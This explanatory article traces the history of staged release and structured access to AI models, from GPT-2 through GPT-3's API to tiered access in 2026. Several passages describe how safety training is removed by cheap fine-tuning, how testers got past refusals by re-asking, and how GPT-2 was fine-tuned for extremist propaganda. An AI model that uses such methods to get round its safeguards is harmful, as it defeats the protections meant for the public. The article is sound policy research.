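# Staged release and structured access to AI models, 2019 to 2026: how the case for a middle path developed

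## Ways of releasing an AI model, and the terms used for them

Staged release and structured access are two options between publishing an AI model outright and keeping it secret. In a staged release, the developer publishes the model in steps and studies the effects between them. Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's servers and people use it under the developer's rules, usually over the internet. In the best-known early case, the American company OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months of 2019. As of late 2026, some of the most capable models, known as frontier models, are available only on restricted terms. Anthropic, another American developer, for example, offers its Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted.

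### Weights, running a model and fine-tuning

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers produce the weights through training, in which a computer works through a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights a little each time, until the outputs improve. A language model's training examples can run to trillions of word fragments, according to a 2024 report on open model weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), but anyone with a copy of the weights and some fairly standard software has a working model.

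Running a model, known as inference, means loading the weights into memory and calculating an output from them. Whether someone can do this at home depends on the size of the file. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes, which must fit in the fast memory of specialised chips. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that this takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the original precision of two bytes per weight, the model needs eleven chips. People who can't afford this can rent the chips by the hour from a cloud company or use a smaller model. A version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has only 8 billion weights and runs on a personal computer. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training a small model on the outputs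 of a large one.

Fine-tuning is further training on a new and much smaller set of examples to adapt a model's weights to a particular purpose, such as drafting legal documents or handling a language that the original developer neglected. It costs far less than training from scratch, though it is still not cheap for the largest models. Fine-tuning every weight of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about eight times what it takes to run the model in its compact form. The most popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

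The same technique can take safeguards out. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and since that habit is itself a pattern in the weights, more training can erase it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. That was an older model, but newer ones have not obviously made the job harder. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of recent downloadable models in 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by simply asking again a few times, as they report in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

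### Open and closed models

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Outsiders use it through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send inputs to the developer's servers and receive outputs. OpenAI opened its first API in June 2020 and described it as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface (OpenAI, 2020). Customers could build products on the company's models without having a copy of them. Some APIs also offer fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer trains the model on them and keeps the altered weights.

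An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and that some, including Meta, attach licence conditions that open-source software would not carry. A company can offer both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI sells access to closed models, and in August 2025 it also published two open-weight ones, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2.

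### Why nobody can recall a published copy

A developer that runs a closed model can watch how people use it, limit the number of requests, suspend an account, fix a weak safeguard for every customer at once, or retire the model. It can do all this because every request passes through its own machines. Someone who has downloaded the weights sends the developer no requests. Toh and Jain conclude that the developer loses each of these controls over that copy, and that the new holder can alter the model and pass it on without the developer knowing. The new holder can also run the model without the filters that the developer placed around it to catch dangerous questions or answers.

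Taking the files down helps only a little. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, from which most people download models, can delete them, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle to casual misuse. But people who have already saved copies can upload them elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7b without a central site, using BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another. Very large or heavily used models, however, tend to run in commercial data centres, so according to NTIA a legal demand to stop is more likely to reach someone who must obey it than it would be with a small model on a laptop.

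Supporters of open release accept that it is permanent. In a joint industry letter arguing for open weights, Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that the original developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Many users value this permanence. AISI lists as one benefit of open weights that they give people a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw.

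### Solaiman's gradient of release

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. The usual classification comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman, who was the lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face. The paper sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels. The more open a release is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study the system, and the harder it is for the developer to control the risks. More closed releases concentrate power in the few organisations rich enough to build such systems.

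| Level | Example | What the user can do | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Read whatever the developer announces | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 in 2019 | Use the parts released so far | What comes next, and when |
| Hosted | Midjourney | Type requests into the developer's own app or site | Who gets in, filters, limits, updates, withdrawal |
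| API | GPT-3 | Connect their own software; sometimes fine-tune | The same, plus which applications and which fine-tuning to allow |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Run, alter and copy the model | Components held back, such as training data; licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Fully open | EleutherAI's GPT-J | All of that, and study the data or repeat the training | At most a licence |

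Moving from hosted access to an API gives the user convenience and some room for research, and the developer can still see every request. Moving from an API to a download is a much bigger change because the developer can no longer see the requests. Most of the argument over release is about this second step.

Access through an API is not fully secure either. Outsiders worked out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by running standard tests through its API. Other researchers, whom Toh and Jain cite, used a fine-tuning API to remove a closed model's safety training. With API access, however, the provider can detect such an attack and cut off the account.

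A developer also chooses whether to gate access, admitting only selected people, or open it to the public. Solaiman treats this choice separately because it arises at several levels. Gating works fairly well for a hosted model, because the developer can revoke a login, but badly for a downloaded one, because recipients can pass the file on. In 2022 Stability AI gave people access to a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and intended to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked after 12 days.

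The gradient also leaves out how many people can use what a developer releases. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues address this by separating availability from access. DeepSeek's v3 model was free to download in early 2025, but running it required about $256,000 worth of chips. The company's own API charged at most $0.27 per million word fragments of input and $1.10 per million of output. A closed model with a good free website may therefore reach far more people, including malicious people with few technical skills, than an open model that needs such expensive hardware. The gradient is still a good measure of how much control the developer has given up.

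### Staged release and structured access are different things

Writers often treat staged release and structured access as the same thing, partly because both can start with a small group having a new model while everyone else waits. In a staged release, the developer publishes something at each stage, normally until the whole model is public. This happened with GPT-2, whose four sizes came out between February and November 2019, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Under structured access, the developer controls how people use the model for as long as it keeps the arrangement going, and may never publish the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

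Anthropic's current range is an example of the second approach. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model. The public version has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology, and vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for the fuller capabilities. This is tiered access, a form of structured access in which different groups get different capabilities. A developer can withdraw such access completely, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model itself. Anthropic made an earlier version, Mythos 5, unavailable to customers for a time during 2026, then restored it to a set of US organisations once the US government had approved.

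Staged release and structured access are not always clearly distinguished. Solaiman's gradient lists staged release as a level alongside hosting and APIs, although it is really a way of moving from one level to another, and her paper notes that GPT-2 would by then count as downloadable. The updated version of the gradient in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no row for staged release. That report uses "staged" for release to progressively larger groups of people, which fits some programmes that never publish the model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic describes how it gave roughly 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, the first model of the Mythos line, in April and then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic kept the weights throughout. A scheme is staged release in the older sense only if its last step is to make the model available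 for download.

The two approaches also fail in different ways. A developer can halt a staged release but cannot undo the stages already completed, and a leak or a rival's equivalent model ends the waiting period early. With structured access, the developer can tighten the rules at any time, but this works only if nobody steals the weights or publishes an equally good model. The second condition holds only for a limited time. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills.

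### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- **February to November 2019:** OpenAI publishes GPT-2 in four steps, from the smallest version to the largest.
- **June 2020:** OpenAI opens an API to its GPT-3 models for approved users and does not publish the weights.
- **January 2022:** Shevlane sets out structured access as a general approach to deploying AI.
- **February 2023:** Solaiman describes the six-level gradient of release.
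- **2024:** NTIA finds that the evidence does not yet justify restricting open weights, as Toh and Jain summarise its report.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1, which Bengio and colleagues rate as comparable to OpenAI's closed o1 on several tests.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners, who use it to look for security flaws.
- **By December 2026:** Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations.

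## Staged release: OpenAI's case for publishing GPT-2 step by step

### The argument of February 2019

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* and said it would not publish the full version, which has 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI did publish a version less than a tenth of that size, with a technical paper and code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

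OpenAI said its reason was the risk of misuse. People could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. Political groups were already doing some of this with fake accounts and teams of paid or volunteer trolls, and a model that generates text would make it cheaper. OpenAI did not know how likely these misuses were. The model was also unreliable. On familiar topics such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

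OpenAI claimed only modest benefits for holding the model back. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the results, but thought the restriction would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It also wanted to set a precedent. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated what to publish, and OpenAI believed AI researchers would have to do the same as their systems grew stronger. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

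In its February announcement, OpenAI did not promise ever to release the full model. It moved from withholding the model to a "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

### The four releases

| Date in 2019 | Weights | Share of full size | What OpenAI published alongside |
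|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Large sets of sample outputs from all four sizes; part of the training data; a first analysis of how to detect the outputs |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report; a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detection model; a "model card" describing known problems |

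Older accounts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, which were OpenAI's original labels for the same models.

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size and how much work a person still had to do. It also considered the demand for good uses, signs of real misuse, and how soon others were likely to publish an equivalent. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million version, so publishing it would add little to what they could do. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a research partner found something worrying or people misused the 774-million version. It set no thresholds for any of these factors, so outsiders could not have known in advance what result would stop the next release.

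OpenAI gave its research partners early access to the larger models. By August there were four partners: Cornell University, which studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation; a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies; the University of Oregon, which developed tests for bias; and the University of Texas at Austin, which studied whether the model's output could still be recognised after the model was fine-tuned. These partners were there to study the model, whereas partners in the restricted programmes of 2026 mostly use theirs to find and fix security flaws.

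### What OpenAI and its partners found

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues collected the results in their report on the release, which they published in August 2019 and revised in November.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether they found news articles credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the GPT-2 samples and selected which ones readers saw, as a disinformation team might. The 72% therefore reflects human selection as well as the model's writing, and unselected samples would presumably have scored lower.

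The Cornell researchers later compared three sizes of the model on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. The increase from 355 to 774 million was more than three times as large, and OpenAI had already published the 774-million version in August. The scores don't measure whether readers changed their minds or how much money a propagandist would save.

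To test deliberate misuse, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and got models that generated propaganda for each. The experiment showed that an extremist group with the skill and interest could do the same, but it could not show whether any such group existed.

Detection was the main hope for defence, but the results were discouraging. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful in practice. Existing methods reached the low to mid 90s and did worse on fine-tuned models. The detector OpenAI published in November caught about 95% of the full model's output. The gap matters because people wrote most online text in 2019. If 1% of a million posts are machine-written and a detector is 95% accurate on both kinds, it catches 9,500 of the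 10,000 machine-written posts but wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so more than four in five of its alarms are false. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be false. OpenAI concluded that platforms would have to combine detectors with human judgment and information about where a text came from. It also acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or real cases, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Detectors worked poorly, so a careful operator could have escaped notice. But the half-size model and a full-size copy by two students, described below, had both been public since August. If either had been very useful to propagandists, somebody would probably have seen signs of it, although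 about ten weeks is a short time to look.

### Was the threat exaggerated?

In *Import AI 375* (2024), Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, recalled the reaction. Some people thought the restriction was strange marketing. Others thought it went against academic norms and the "open" in OpenAI's name, or saw a group of young people making claims about a world they didn't understand. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) records two positions taken by Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. He first criticised the delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. Later, when his own team published a model in full, he argued that they were dangerous and should be open for that reason, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse.

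OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* responded to the argument that Photoshop had also made fakery easier without causing disaster. The essay argued that fake media was now easier to produce than ever, and that people relied more than ever on social media to learn what was true.

Looking back, Clark thinks OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about when they would come and how much they would matter. Every misuse OpenAI listed did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came years later. The most disruptive use as of 2024, churning out low-grade content to make money, was not on the list. Clark gives two reasons for the error. OpenAI had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but few groups had comparable skills, and large-scale misuse didn't happen until there were tools that anybody could use.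 It had also run too few experiments. For instance, it tested how readers responded to fake news but had no experiment behind its warning about impersonation.

Clark's account supports the critics on GPT-2 itself. It is less damaging to the argument for caution, since OpenAI had said from the beginning that it didn't know how bad the misuse would be and wanted time to find out. But it does undermine the idea that a developer can time a restriction well through foresight.

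### Were academics shut out?

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, published a case for releasing the model in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He thought the arguments for release had received too little careful attention, though he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it. He also thought that analysing malicious use required people from several disciplines and a good knowledge of how related fields had handled the problem.

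Researchers who wanted to check OpenAI's results had to guess at much of what OpenAI had done, because they lacked the data and the training code. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, report in *OpenGPT-2*, a paper they wrote with colleagues, that they tried several times without success to contact the GPT-2 researchers and ask how they had built and evaluated the model.

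OpenAI's answer was the partnerships and the published samples, about 250,000 for each model and setting. These were enough for studies of detection and bias, but OpenAI chose the four partners and could have ended their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that outside auditors in such an arrangement may hesitate to report unflattering results if they fear losing early access, and proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access. OpenAI had no such board in 2019, but the partners' findings on propaganda and credibility were still unflattering, so the fear may not have mattered much in this case.

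The Brown students partly filled the gap when they rebuilt OpenAI's dataset to train their copy of GPT-2. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and published the result as OpenWebText. In April 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

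### The replications

Gokaslan and Cohen published their own model with 1.5 billion weights in late August 2019, days after OpenAI released the half-size version. They were master's students who had never worked on language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study fake news, and trained their model on computers that Google provided free. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most standard tests.

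Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that they had shown it was not. If two newcomers could copy it, many others could too, including malicious ones. They added that large language models were the best available tool for recognising machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had made an earlier, less successful copy. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it, again with free computing from Google. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He decided against it after discussions with OpenAI and others. With OpenAI's help he also found that his model was much weaker than he had thought. On perplexity, the usual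 measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and Leahy's copy 43.79 for a standard collection of Wikipedia articles (lower is better). On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. In his *Addendum* he judged the copy no more dangerous at writing text than the smallest GPT-2, although somebody might still have used it as a shortcut to a better one.

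Leahy had as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed its paper as closely as he could. The difference came from details of the training setup, some of which OpenAI had not published. Withholding them slowed down a capable student, though he believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them. Better-equipped groups had fewer problems, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had replicated GPT-2.

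OpenAI could answer that it had predicted this in February, and that until late August none of these groups had published a full-size copy. Hugging Face decided in May not to release a large version. The Grover researchers at first gave their largest model only to people who asked for it by email, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It was also fragile, because it would fail if any one of these groups published.

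Clark now suspects that the restriction led to more copies than an open release would have, because other groups saw OpenAI break with the normal practice of publishing and wanted to prove it wrong. His theory can't be tested. The Brown students' stated motives fit it fairly well, but the Grover team had its own reason to build a model and at first followed OpenAI's example.

### How much time the restriction bought

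The restriction lasted 264 days, or just under nine months, from the announcement on 14 February to the final release on 5 November, a date that The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) confirms. But anyone could download the Brown students' copy in late August, which cuts the delay to a little over six months. It was shorter still for groups able to train their own model. The delay was longest for people who could run a model but not build one, and even they could use a version half the size from August.

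Defences improved little in that time. Detection accuracy was in the low to mid 90 percent range in August and about 95% in November, far below what OpenAI thought necessary. The nine months did give OpenAI a better idea of how convincing the text was, evidence that fine-tuning for propaganda worked, and a first look at whether anyone was doing it. Solaiman later noted that there is no standard interval between stages, and that substantial research on social effects usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years. By that standard, OpenAI's schedule allowed reasonable time to learn about the threat, but not enough to build protection against it.

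A longer restriction would also have run into falling costs. Clark puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at $100,000, after doubling a public estimate to be safe, and estimates that by 2024 it cost at most $500. He argues that no developer can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years.

By November, other developers had already released larger language models. OpenAI still published the full GPT-2, mainly to give future developers an example of a complete staged release. It also did so because the weights would help people building detectors, which worked better when trained on the output of larger models, and because readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already available. The last stage can hardly have reduced misuse, since people could already download larger models, but it was valuable as a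 precedent, which had been one of OpenAI's two aims from the start.

### When does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

OpenAI had described the release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the term comes from, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program privately warns its maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. Gokaslan pointed out that the wait in software is often only about a month, far shorter than OpenAI's. The Grover team argued that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to know what they were facing.

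Shevlane and Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, doubted that either side could rely on the comparison. They argued that what each side gains determines whether publishing a piece of research prevents more misuse than it enables. Shevlane later classed the GPT-2 release as selective disclosure.

An attacker gains little from a publication if he could have discovered the same thing himself or learned it from other attackers, or if he lacks the skill or money to apply it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the research but not to produce it. For GPT-2, this means people who could download and run a model but could not spend $50,000 on training one or borrow the computers to do it.

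How much defenders gain from disclosure depends partly on whether they already knew of the problem and how many people will work on a solution once they hear of it. It also depends on whether a good solution exists and how easily it can be distributed. In software, programmers can often write a fix within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Defence can be much harder in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. There is still no vaccine for HIV, which limits how far publishing the details of a comparable new virus could help doctors.

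On this test GPT-2 looks more like the locks than like software, because no update can make readers less credulous and the detectors were too inaccurate to work alone. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. Their analysis leaves out the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and economic growth, which may outweigh a loss in security.

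They also answered the argument that a laboratory may as well publish because somebody else soon will. Every laboratory can make this argument, and if all of them act on it, nobody ever holds anything back. They argued that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good reply to a laboratory that could help establish a common rule, but it is less persuasive where such a rule is unlikely to hold. The informal rule of 2019 lasted about six months.

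The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups, took on the attempt to write a common rule. It hosted a dinner with OpenAI on the subject in spring 2019, began a joint project with the company that June, and held two public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in May 2020. The institute's suggestions included tools to help researchers decide what to publish, a network of peers to consult, and extra pages in papers, along with a required statement of a project's broader impact.

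The results appeared in May 2021 as Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which makes six recommendations for individual researchers, leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals. It recommends, among other things, that researchers write openly about the harm their work might lead to, that research leaders review possible consequences earlier in a project, and that conferences make such consequences part of peer review. These are rules for scientific papers, and conference reviewers had no say in how OpenAI released GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. By then OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for almost a year without publishing its weights.

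## API-first launches and their open rivals, 2020 to 2023

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and opened an API to it on 11 June. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product and became the standard example of how to release a risky model while controlling access to it. Shevlane later based his theory of structured access on the API.

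### Why OpenAI sold access to GPT-3

OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, including its work on safety and policy. The models were so expensive and difficult to run that few organisations besides large companies could have used the weights, while small businesses could afford an API. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse. It could not predict what people would do with the models, so it thought starting with a few users and adding others over time was "inherently safer" than publishing something it could not take back.

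GPT-3 was indeed expensive to run. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 350 gigabytes, which would have filled eleven of the 32-gigabyte chips common in data centres in 2020. The expense is a reason to offer an API, but a company can do that and also release the weights. The case for withholding them therefore depends on revenue and misuse, because anyone with a copy could have set up a competing service or a spam operation without OpenAI's permission.

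OpenAI had changed its position on revenue within a year. TechTalks points out that when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI wrote that building a product would mean changing its focus, and that it intended to license some of its technology instead. OpenAI later told NTIA that it had felt confident enough to publish GPT-2 because it saw no significant misuse. GPT-3 was much more capable than any earlier language model, so the question of misuse came up again.

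### What developers had to do

Developers started on a waiting list. OpenAI (2020) reported receiving tens of thousands of applications by September. The developers it admitted could experiment with the model, but they needed separate approval before offering an app to the public.

To get this approval, developers filled in a form for OpenAI. They described the application in no more than five lines, gave the maximum length of inputs and outputs, and explained how they would prevent misuse and who the users would be. They also had to send a video of up to two minutes per feature, showing what happened when someone typed something irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI usually answered within two business days with an approval, a question or a refusal.

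Reviewers looked mainly at how open-ended the application was, because users who could generate large amounts of text from any prompt could easily misuse it. According to Shevlane, OpenAI considered keyword extraction generally safe, banned spam, and judged tools for writing social media posts case by case. It did not want developers to build a general chatbot, but would probably accept one that answered only mathematics questions. A developer could build such a chatbot by placing a few sample exchanges, including one in which the chatbot declines to discuss politics, before each user's question. OpenAI could see these prompts, so it could notice if the developer later removed the restriction.

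The approval process was not very demanding for a simple product. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for developers, takes the reader through an application that answers questions only from a prepared file. OpenAI's guidelines classed this kind of application as "almost-always approvable".

After approving an application, OpenAI limited how many requests it could send and how much text it could generate, and monitored its traffic for violations. OpenAI also kept changing the rules. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025) has four entries for 2021, one of which made clear that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed. On OpenAI's forum, in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that the company had ruled out an application halfway through its development, and suspected that the ban on romantic chatbots was meant to protect OpenAI from bad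 publicity. Another developer replied with an example of a real risk, a test chatbot that ran without content filters and repeatedly said that racist words were not racist.

### How OpenAI enforced the rules

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the model writes the story, was one of the best-known GPT-3 applications. In 2021 a new monitoring system detected that some players' prompts were leading the game to produce sexual scenes involving children, and OpenAI asked the game's maker, Latitude, to act immediately, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021).

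Latitude gives its own account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. OpenAI let it choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude rushed out a filter that flagged many innocent stories and banned some players by mistake. To keep to OpenAI's policy, its staff also read players' stories, which players saw as an invasion of privacy. Community members then found abusive text in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the model. Latitude removed the text, trained a new model, and found on further review that OpenAI's base model also contained abusive text. Latitude had banned some players for text they had not written. It stopped the manual checks in August 2021 and later moved to other AI providers.

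The developer Jason Rohrer lost access to GPT-3 altogether. He ran Project December, a site where people could create their own chatbots, and one user had made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. OpenAI worried that people would train racist or overtly sexual chatbots and asked Rohrer to add an automated monitoring tool, among other changes. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that he refused because he considered users' conversations with the chatbots private, and that OpenAI began cutting him off.

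Both cases show that OpenAI could enforce its rules after launch, but that enforcement had drawbacks for users. OpenAI could supervise an application only if it or the developer monitored what people typed, and the players and developers could appeal only to OpenAI.

### What OpenAI relaxed, and why

OpenAI abolished the waiting list for its API on 18 November 2021, after 17 months, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately (OpenAI 2021). It said that better safeguards had made this possible, including models that followed instructions more reliably, a free content filter and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI still reviewed applications built on the API before they launched, and it published a list of banned content that included hate speech, malware, spam and political campaigning. It also banned adult content, because its system could not reliably separate harmful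 material from acceptable material.

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also encountered spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had limited the length of outputs because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that these limits had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be a bigger danger. This is good evidence for one of OpenAI's 2020 arguments, that a developer that can't predict misuse benefits from being able to change the rules.

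OpenAI next dropped its application review and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. From October 2022, developers who followed its policies no longer had to wait for approval, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. Three weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a general chatbot of the kind it had discouraged its customers from building, although it had trained the model behind it to refuse many harmful requests.

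### The Microsoft licence

On 22 September 2020, three months after the API opened, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive. GeekWire reported that other customers could still use the API, but only Microsoft would have access to the model's code and underlying advances.

The licence weakened the argument that OpenAI had to keep GPT-3 to itself for safety. The deal was still compatible with concern about misuse, because giving a copy to one large company with good security is much less risky than publishing it. But making the deal exclusive shut out other companies that could have protected the weights equally well, which had an obvious commercial benefit and no clear safety benefit.

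### The joint principles of June 2022

By 2022 several companies sold access to language models through APIs, and their rules differed. AI21 Labs let developers run a demonstration without special requirements as long as fewer than 100 people a month used it. Beyond that, they had to add a way for users to report inappropriate output.

On 2 June 2022 Cohere, a Canadian developer, joined OpenAI and AI21 in publishing a common set of principles, which appear in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). They recommend that providers:

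- prohibit harmful uses such as spam, fraud and classifying people by protected characteristics, and build systems to enforce the rules;
- test models, reduce bias and unsafe behaviour, and document known weaknesses;
- consult people from varied backgrounds, publish what they learn about misuse, and treat workers well, including those who review harmful outputs.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft published statements supporting the principles. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, welcomed them as a first step but wanted more voices from universities, industry and civil society. He said the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

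The three companies hoped the principles would be useful for any release strategy, including publishing the weights. But most of the enforcement measures they listed, such as rate limits, monitoring and approval of applications, work only if the provider runs the model. The principles were voluntary and did not address when a model is too dangerous to publish. Four months later, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval.

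### The open rivals

While these companies were agreeing on how to run an API, others were giving out weights.

| Model | Released | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B | March 2021 to February 2022 | Up to 20 billion | Anyone may download and use them |
| Meta's OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | Researchers on request; no commercial use |
| BigScience's BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone may download it; licence bans certain uses |
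| Stability AI's Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | About 1 billion | Anyone may download it; licence bans certain uses |
| Meta's LLaMA | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | Researchers on request; no commercial use |
| Meta's Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | Anyone who accepts the licence; commercial use allowed, except by the largest companies without permission |

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open model like GPT-3. One of its founders was Connor Leahy, the student who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2. In *Why release a large language model*, the group argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model. The group described commercial APIs as close to "security theatre", since restricting access required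 little of large companies and let them claim to have contributed to safety. Meanwhile, outside researchers needed the weights to study how such models work.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) added in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, the paper on EleutherAI's largest model of the period, that those who opposed release only wanted to stop other people from using language models and did not propose to stop using them themselves. The group thought companies and governments able to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual.

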